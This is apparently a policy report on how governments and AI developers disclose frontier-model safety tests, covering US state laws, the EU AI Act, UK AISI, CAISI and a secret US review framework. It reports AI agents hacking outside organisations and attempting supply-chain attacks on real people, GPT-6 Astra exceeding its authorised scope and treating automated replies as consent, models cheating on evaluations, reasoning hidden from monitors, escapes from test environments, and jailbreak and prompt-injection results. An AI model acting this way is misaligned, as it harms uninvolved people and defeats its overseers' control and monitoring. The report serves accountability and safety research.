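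Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The early reports may contain very little, since few companies build frontier models and the definition is narrow. The Attorney General must report on whistleblowers' complaints in the same form. SB 53 requires no annual report on the internal-use summaries, so legislators may never learn what they contain.

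The law bars a developer from punishing employees who assess or manage these risks if they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It does not give the same protection to employees who go to a journalist.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. The most obvious difference is New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

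New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. Under the RAISE Act, this office can make rules and may consider further publication requirements, including for information after an incident, so the public could learn more without a new statute. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership and contacts, and the office must publish a list of those that have filed. The list will show which companies accept that they are large developers. California publishes no such list.

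New York's secrecy clause may contain a drafting error. Section 1422 of the Act requires developers to submit summaries about internal use, but the exemption from the state's records law refers to reports under section 1421. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislators intended, though someone requesting the summaries could argue that it doesn't cover them.

Illinois requires the independent audits that California had dropped. The audit and framework duties start on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage, a large developer would hire an auditor each year with no financial interest in the company, and could not tie the fee to the findings. The auditor could read unredacted documents, but the developer could require this to happen on its premises and restrict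 note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. They can ask for access to the report, but the engrossed text allows redactions there too, so the auditor, a private firm paid by the developer, would see more than the state does.

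The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, including whether it published its test results, and must describe any material departures. A developer with a lax framework could pass easily, but the public would still get a document that the developer didn't write. The engrossed bill also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make the summaries easier to compare, but only if developers had measured similar things.

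### The European model report

The EU's AI Act gives the public very little information about safety tests. In Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must document certain information and supply it to authorities or to companies that build on the model. The provider must also publish a summary of its training content, but this mainly helps copyright holders. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 also requires the provider to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but not to publish the evaluations.

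The safety and security chapter of the code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Before putting a model on the European market, a developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report. It describes the model, the risk assessments and their results, the safeguards, the work of any outside evaluators, and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, normally receives the report by the day of release. The developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it.

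The code requires less disclosure to the public than to the AI Office. A developer has to publish a summarised version of its model report only if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would weaken its safeguards. The AI Office must apply the confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the Act to the documents it receives. In the case of the 40 hacking tasks, the office could learn about every task and every failure, while the public might learn only that the developer had tested for cyber risk, or nothing at all.

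The European rules give the authority more information about a released model than SB 53 does, but guarantee the public less. Europeans still benefit from the Californian law, because they can read the system cards that developers publish on their websites to comply with it.

The code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the AI Office in some other way that it does.

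### Enforcement so far

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a European Commission official confirming that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public. Officials did not say how long before. The AI Office could not yet fine anyone, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

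The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act in the month they took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday, so the earlier date seems more likely. In one set of requests, the Commission asked about security, independent external evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content.

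Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model under Article 92. UK AISI and CAISI have no such power.

The public has learned little from the safety requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the first use of the powers but did not name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI and Anthropic were named in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post that relays a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office had sent them requests because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen's description of these requests closely matches the August safety requests, so they are probably the same.

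Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the hacking incidents. One possible obstacle is the Act's exemption for research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. If that exemption applies, the AI Office would have weaker powers over a developer's riskiest experiments than over its finished products.

In an early US dispute over SB 53, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and read the framework more narrowly. The dispute shows the weakness of a law that holds companies to their own frameworks, since vague wording gives a company a defence. Only the Attorney General can seek civil penalties under SB 53, and neither the RAISE Act nor SB 315 lets private citizens sue over violations, so a group like the Midas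 Project can complain but cannot take a company to court.

### Federal moves against the state laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order in December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also asked the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

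An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York and Illinois went ahead with their laws. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models operate across the country. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as a basis for a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism".

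A federal standard could leave the states with less information. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, even if those rules do not require a report to California. New York has a similar provision, but developers that use it must send the state copies of their federal reports.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a testing agreement with CAISI counted as such a contract and forbade the developer to mention the test, the developer could argue that it need not mention the test in its California report. The RAISE Act has no equivalent clause.

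### What the authorities have to publish

None of these laws requires an authority to publish safety test findings. In the three American states, developers report on their own tests to the state, which does no testing under these laws. The states' annual reports cover incidents in anonymised form. Those of New York and Illinois also include recommendations and anything else the responsible office considers relevant to frontier model safety. This could include test results, but the offices are not required to report them. New York's first report is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

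The Commission must publish a list of the models that pose systemic risk, subject to business confidentiality. Article 92 does not require the AI Office to release the results when it evaluates a model itself. The Act can therefore give officials much more information about a model, while the public learns only that the model is on the list. Whether this makes people safer depends on how officials use the information, which outsiders will have trouble judging without seeing the information themselves.

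The three American state laws could indirectly lead to the disclosure of a government-run test. They require large developers to summarise the extent to which "third-party evaluators" took part in their risk assessments, but none of them defines the term. If it includes public agencies, a developer might have to disclose that CAISI had tested its model. The developer could probably leave CAISI out if it did not rely on the agency's work in its own assessment.

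## Government testers that publish their findings

UK AISI and CAISI test many of the same American models. UK AISI publishes detailed findings on several of them by name, but CAISI has published very little about them since 2024.

### How the agencies obtain models

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The agreements let the institute receive major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, found that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier developer.

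The institute published two reports within four months of signing, although the agreements did not provide for publication. It had not promised to continue publishing, so it could stop without breaking the agreements.

When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it disclosed that it had renegotiated its two older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the agreements are meant to share information, encourage developers to improve their products, and help the government understand AI capabilities and international competition. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, and some tests can take place in classified environments. The announcement does not mention publishing results. Reuters reporters Rozen, Acharya and Shakil later found that details of the May agreements had disappeared from the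 Commerce Department's website.

UK AISI also gets access to models through a mix of voluntary arrangements. It reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. In April 2024, the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. UK AISI signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day CAISI did. It also works with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models.

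The two agencies' terms for getting models therefore seem too similar to explain why one publishes so much more than the other.

### What CAISI has published

The first results of the British-American partnership were joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and on OpenAI's o1 in December. Each institute ran its own tests and compared the new model with older ones. The American institute gave o1 40 public hacking challenges. It solved 18 (45 per cent), while the best comparison model solved 14 (35 per cent). A difference of four challenges is weak evidence for ranking one model above the other.

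The institutes called their findings preliminary because they had worked with limited time and resources. The report on Claude came out about four weeks after the model's release, and the report on o1 about two weeks after. Both reports named the model tested and gave scores, which few government documents had done before.

CAISI had completed 40-odd evaluations by May 2026, but only a handful of public reports can be matched to them. Even if there were six, they would make up at most 15 per cent of the total. The comparison is rough because one report can cover several models, CAISI has not explained what it counts as a single evaluation, and it may have tested some models more than once.

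CAISI's best-known report since its renaming is the September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, against 8 per cent for the American reference models. CAISI also found that AI agents built on that model were, on average, 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with.

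These results describe the models alone, so they do not show how well a company could protect its customers by adding its own safeguards. The comparison still helps a business choosing a model to build on, since many businesses will add few safeguards.

CAISI has since assessed other Chinese models, including GLM-5.2. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to AISI, they found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability.

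### Chinese and American models

CAISI has reported more fully on Chinese models than on those of its American partners, at least since it took its current role in 2025. Its prominent public evaluations assess Chinese models and include American models mainly for comparison. The two reports devoted to American models date from 2024, when the agency had a different name and served a different administration.

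Access accounts for part of the difference. These Chinese models are open-weight, while testing an unreleased American model involves trade secrets, and its developer may object to publication. Publishing an American model's capabilities could also alert attackers to what they might soon be able to do.

Neither reason fully explains why CAISI has published so little about American models after their release. UK AISI has access to unreleased models from the same companies and publishes its findings on them. It also has to protect trade secrets, and it can consult an intelligence agency's cyber specialists about the risks.

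Policy probably accounts for much of the rest. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of how closely they followed Communist Party talking points. NIST also says the testing agreements should help the government understand international competition, among other subjects. A report that a Chinese model trails its American rivals serves that purpose, but the government also wants American companies to sell their products abroad, which makes a report that an American model is dangerous more awkward.

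In June, *White House Restricts Public AI Safety Reports Amid Security Concerns* (Mahasenan, 2026) described the White House's halt to CAISI's public reports. The Kimi K3 assessment still appeared a month later, but UK AISI published it on its own website, so it does not show that CAISI was free to publish alone. Its publication is consistent with a less strict rule for Chinese models.

CAISI has published most of its results for Chinese models but almost none for American ones, so readers cannot judge how the two groups compare on the unpublished tests. None of this suggests that the evaluations of Chinese models are wrong.

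### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The test included short, separate hacking problems and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps. AISI found continued improvement on the short problems and a significant advance on the ranges.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the short problems as a suite of 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. On the expert tasks, Mythos Preview had an average pass rate of 68.6 per cent. UK AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 71.4 per cent. The older GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 48.6 per cent. The 2.8-point gap between the top two models is small given that only some of the 95 tasks are at expert level, but their lead over the older models is much more convincing.

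The main range in these tests was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts. The website Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts in April and six of ten later, but says it could not confirm the figures at their source. The April figure, if correct, shows that Mythos Preview could complete the attack. But it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so it does not show whether the model was better at the task than GPT-5.5.

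UK AISI also publishes general reasons to doubt its own scores, which few developers would do. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also showed that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the most advanced models seem to be improving. A success rate published without that limit can therefore mislead, even if it is accurate.

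The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 drew on two years of tests across many models. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025. The time that the institute's staff needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between generations. Every system tested remained vulnerable, and protection varied between companies. These trends are useful to a minister planning for the next few years, but a customer choosing a product needs to know which company did badly.

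The institute has also reported on a test it ran badly in July 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had given the models access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters to measure what they could do. The instructions had named the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. OpenAI added in its own account that two of the 19 events involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

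In the worst event, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other people rely on. Its targets were real people with no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), UK AISI examined the model's reasoning during the attempt. Because the incident might have been a fluke, it then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how often the model behaved this way under a range of conditions. UK AISI had a strong interest in playing the incident down, but it published the name of the model, the conditions of the test and its own part in the failure.

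### What UK AISI withholds

In its 2024 statement on its approach to evaluations, UK AISI said it would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. It said it would publish a selection of results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive or national security information. This gives the institute wide discretion, because "sensitive" could describe almost any finding about a dangerous capability.

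It now publishes more about its methods than that statement implies. Its September 2026 report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, describes how the testers generated their scenarios and reproduces the starting instructions for five of them. It has also released much of the software it uses to run evaluations. Anyone who wants to dispute its findings can use this material.

In its Zero Energy report of December 2026, AISI wrote that the models' "capabilities likely exceed what we have shared in this blog", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Engadget took this to mean that the results were a minimum and that a longer or better test might find more. That is the natural reading, since AISI also said that better tools, bigger budgets or human guidance could improve the results. But the remark could also mean that AISI had seen more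 than it was willing to publish.

Ministers can see findings before the public does. Britain's prime minister received the Zero Energy results before he spoke about human control of AI on 30 November, the day before they were published, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Early briefing is normal for a government body and gives officials time to prepare advice, but it also means the government could influence when a report is published, if not its contents.

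UK AISI does not appear to have published a general rule on whether developers may read, correct or approve its drafts, so readers have to guess what rights a developer has. METR, by contrast, has told readers in several cases who could edit or approve its text. Letting developers correct factual errors would be reasonable, but letting them block publication would make UK AISI's reports much less valuable.

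The best available evidence is what UK AISI has published. Its report on GPT-6 Astra includes extracts from the model's private reasoning and findings that OpenAI probably would not have chosen to publicize. OpenAI either had no veto or did not use it. OpenAI then let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra before release, so the institute did not lose its access over the critical report. This is only one case, and a smaller developer with more to lose might react differently.

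### Three accounts of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, UK AISI and the US government all had reason to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. The public record of their findings is very uneven.

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026, the day the model launched. The system card describes Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had earlier been unable to rule that level out, and says it reached a firm conclusion after the model found and combined flaws in a browser and in a hardened operating system. The company released Astra with stronger protections against misuse and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all uses in which the model can operate tools.

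OpenAI also described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Some of the evidence came from a simulation of OpenAI staff's coding work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI recorded 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks. But Astra got more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

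The card also reports a decline. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, so monitors that read the reasoning could miss more. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliable behaviour in other settings.

On 28 September, UK AISI published its own report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested whether the model would attack people outside the limits of a test, as Mythos 5 had in July. They used a language model to write 100 scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra faced a difficult hacking exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be available by accident. The instructions listed the networks the model was allowed to attack, which did not include the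 public internet.

The researchers ran each scenario five times, with a limit of 200 turns. They simulated everything the model could reach, usually with Anthropic's Opus 5, so no attack could affect a real person. They turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters designed to block this kind of activity, and could read Astra's raw reasoning.

In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra reached the last stage of an attack, trying to deliver malicious code to a software project outside the exercise. The rate was 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which the testers ran on fewer scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These rates include attempts that the project's simulated owner blocked.

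The five runs of each scenario are likely to have similar results, so 500 runs contain less information than 500 different scenarios would. In the worst case, all five runs of each scenario would end the same way, leaving only 100 independent results. The 95 per cent interval would then be about 20 to 38 per cent for Astra and about 2 to 11 per cent for Sol. These intervals do not overlap, so Astra's higher rate in these scenarios is probably not due to chance.

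Souly and colleagues also retested the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often acted against outside targets, adding one sentence to the instructions to make clear that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Astra acted against outside targets in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. The added sentence helped a great deal, but a developer could not rely on it alone.

Astra also asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs on those ten scenarios. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs, including some in which it had already noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Requests for permission offer little protection if the model treats any reply as consent.

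The main limit on these findings is that Astra may have noticed that its surroundings were simulated. A model that suspects nobody is at risk might attack more freely than it would in the real world. The researchers think this may explain some of the behaviour but still find it concerning. They also expect OpenAI's safeguards would have blocked much of it. However, some runs ended before the model had finished an attack, so a longer test could have produced higher rates.

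OpenAI found that Astra misbehaved about half as often as Sol, while UK AISI found that Astra reached the last stage of misbehaviour, an attack, more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings can be true. OpenAI's figure comes from simulated everyday coding tasks, in which serious misbehaviour was rare for both models. UK AISI built scenarios to provoke one kind of misbehaviour, so its figure does not estimate how often Astra would attack anyone in normal use. Greater skill may also explain part of the difference, because a less capable model can get stuck before the last stage.

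Someone who read only the system card could reasonably have concluded that Astra was safer than Sol in the ways that mattered. UK AISI's report shows an important exception, but the report came out 25 days after the release began.

The US government has published far less. In August OpenAI promised to have "relevant government agencies" test Astra, but the commitment didn't name them. No American agency appears to have published findings on the model. The White House planned to give the details of its review framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

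| Kind of information | OpenAI | UK AISI, September 2026 | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Definition of the Critical level and the safeguards it requires | Which targets counted as outside the exercise; no pass mark for release | Shared only with companies in the scheme |
| Participants | OpenAI and outside testers such as the security firm Gray Swan | The researchers by name; Astra, Sol and GPT-5.5 | No public statement on who tested Astra |
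| Terms of access | Whether product safeguards were active in particular tests | Access before release, with classifiers off and raw reasoning visible | None published for Astra |
| Methods | Descriptions of tests, including a simulation of internal coding tasks | 100 scenarios, five runs each, up to 200 turns | None published for Astra |
| Results | 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks | Attack rates of 29.2, 6.3 and 0 per cent | None published for Astra |
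| Decisions | Release with extra monitoring and stronger protections against misuse | Advice to rely on isolation and monitoring as well as alignment; no power over release | None published for Astra |

American officials may have tested Astra more thoroughly than either of the others. If so, the public cannot learn from the work or check it.

### The request to let American agencies go first

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

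A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American models were secure before partners received them. The official also gave the reason that "they're American companies" and described the approach as existing policy for every new frontier model.

Security is a reasonable argument for this order. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, the first government to test it can start fixing its own systems, and each additional tester is another place from which the model could leak or cause damage. UK AISI's July incident showed that a well-funded agency can lose control of a test. But this argument supports a short delay and strict security rules, and the request as reported had no deadline.

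Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, describing the model as available only to a set of American organisations. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. The British government played down the effect of the request, and officials insisted that the two countries were working closely together, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

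The order of testing matters to the public because the two agencies treat their findings so differently. If CAISI tests a model first and publishes nothing, and UK AISI receives the model late, customers have only the developer's account when they start using it. If UK AISI never receives the model, customers may never get a government's account.

The White House reversed its request within weeks. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, cites the Telegraph's report of 11 October. Neither the companies nor the president's representatives had confirmed the change when Reuters published. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count a 17-day interruption, which matches the time between the first news reports of the request and of its reversal. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first of those reports, so the gap was longer for that model.

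Testing before release resumed. OpenAI told reporters in December that UK AISI had examined a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before the model went on sale, according to TRT Haber. The institute published its findings about two weeks after the launch.

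## The unpublished US testing framework of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up the American scheme for reviewing new models before release. The order is public, but the White House has not published the framework that agencies wrote to carry it out. The Commerce Department also does not appear to have published the evaluation it relied on later that month, when it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models.

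### Executive Order 14409

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, deals mostly with defending American computer networks. Section 3, on new models, gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to complete two tasks, in consultation with White House officials and NIST.

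One task was to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. This could mean setting the threshold or deciding which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as both, and objects that the director would write and apply the standard with no outside expert to catch errors.

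In the example of the 40 hacking tasks, the NSA would keep the tasks and the pass mark secret. The developer might learn how its model had done, because the order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the developer might not know beforehand whether its model would count as covered. Outsiders also get no chance to comment on the threshold, although they normally do when a federal agency sets a standard.

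The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. The developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. The partners would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

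Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Developers have good reason to want these protections when they hand over an unreleased product. But the order does not specify how long the nondisclosure terms last, or whether they cover test results as well as the model. The order does not require agencies to publish their findings, and depending on how officials wrote the nondisclosure terms, an agency might be unable to do so even after the model was on sale.

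The benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore fall below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service noted that major developers might also decline to take part, that the criteria might be narrow, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks.

Section 3 ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. This limits what officials can do under that section, but they keep their powers under other laws, which section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Section 5 also states that the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government.

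The order classifies the benchmarking process, but it does not say that the voluntary framework is classified.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies put the order into effect. The story, which the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter and named Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The same people said White House officials had also told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which would explain why Reuters later found the details missing.

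A White House spokeswoman replied that Cairncross was doing excellent work and that the whole administration was working closely together. Her quoted statement neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. The Associated Press also found in November that the reports on American models had stopped, so there is little doubt about that. The claims about who ordered the halt, and why, depend much more on the Journal's sources.

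According to those sources, some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model evaluation. Some also thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The halt may instead have been a temporary pause while agencies worked out their new roles, but this more innocent explanation became less convincing after the framework's August deadline passed and the reports did not return.

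*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, cites two unnamed sources who said that CAISI was continuing its evaluations and research as before. The halt therefore reduced what the public could learn from CAISI's tests, but not necessarily the number of tests.

### The August 2026 framework

On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by its 1 August deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official accepted that the document might be unclassified, but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

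White House staff went through the framework with companies the next day. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Forlini described the text as a draft and could not establish whether it was final. The official's statement that it was complete may still be true if the White House had finished its own version and was open to changes.

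Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which relied on several unnamed people briefed on the meetings.

| Subject | Text of the order | Account of Axios' unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with no clear definition of either |
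| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with a statement that nothing in the framework restricts them once released |
| Version to be tested | Not specified | Preferably one close to the public release |
| Security during the review | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, limits on which staff can use the model, detailed logs of access |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides what is covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
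| Trusted partners | Chosen by developer and government together | Unclear who qualifies, or whether foreign governments can |

If this account is right, the framework's most surprising feature is that it excludes open models. Once a developer has released a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, remove the safeguards and keep using the result, so a warning before release would be especially valuable. CAISI can test open models without permission, as it did with GLM-5.2, but only after they are released. Axios' sources did not give a reason for the exclusion, but the White House may have wanted to reassure developers who feared that the framework would lead to restrictions on open models.

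The preference for nearly finished models is sensible, because results from an early version may not apply to the product that customers receive. Outside testers had this problem with GPT-4 in 2023. But a developer who hands over a model shortly before launch has less time to fix any problems the government finds.

An outsider cannot tell from either column whether a particular model is covered. The NSA's threshold is secret, and the reported definition depends on two terms that the framework apparently does not define. Axios' sources expected the framework to exclude many companies with less advanced models, and companies that the White House did not invite to the meetings had no way to check whether it covered them.

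### CAISI's leadership and independence

CAISI had no permanent leader, according to an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News. Its new director lost his job in April, within days of starting. Transformer identifies him as Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and reports that he lasted four days and was removed partly because of the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

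Transformer puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which is more than its regular budget because it includes half of a $10 million federal loan spread over two years.

The informal reporting line to the White House may not have been settled, since the Associated Press's two unnamed sources for it knew of "ongoing conversations" about it. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre and pointed instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early December, companies building AI models met government officials to discuss a separate voluntary accord the companies had signed in September. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), the companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and wanted an independent committee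 to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they were keeping to the accord.

CAISI has little formal protection from political pressure. Transformer points out that no statute defines its current responsibilities, and neither federal agencies nor developers are legally required to act on its findings. The changes of director are better documented than the informal reporting line and may be better evidence about the centre's independence. A director who can be dismissed after four days would take a considerable risk by publishing a report that the White House disliked.

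None of these accounts contains evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. But while the centre publishes nothing about American models, outsiders have no findings to compare with the evidence, so they could not detect an alteration.

### Guidance published in autumn 2026

CAISI did publish other work. On 16 October, together with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), it released ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while a company is training or testing AI agents. Several companies had admitted that summer that their agents had escaped from test environments.

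According to a detailed summary in The Vanguard USA, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. They advise operators to give agents access only to what their tasks require, and to route any internet connection through a monitored gateway. Operators can also plant "canaries", which are decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it should not. After an incident, they should check that the monitoring and shutdown systems work before restarting any agents.

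The last practice is to share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. The agencies also ask developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA. The guidance, as The Vanguard USA describes it, does not commit the agencies to publishing those reports.

On 24 November, CAISI released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much AI improves a person's ability to do a task. A typical study compares people with access to a model to people without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence".

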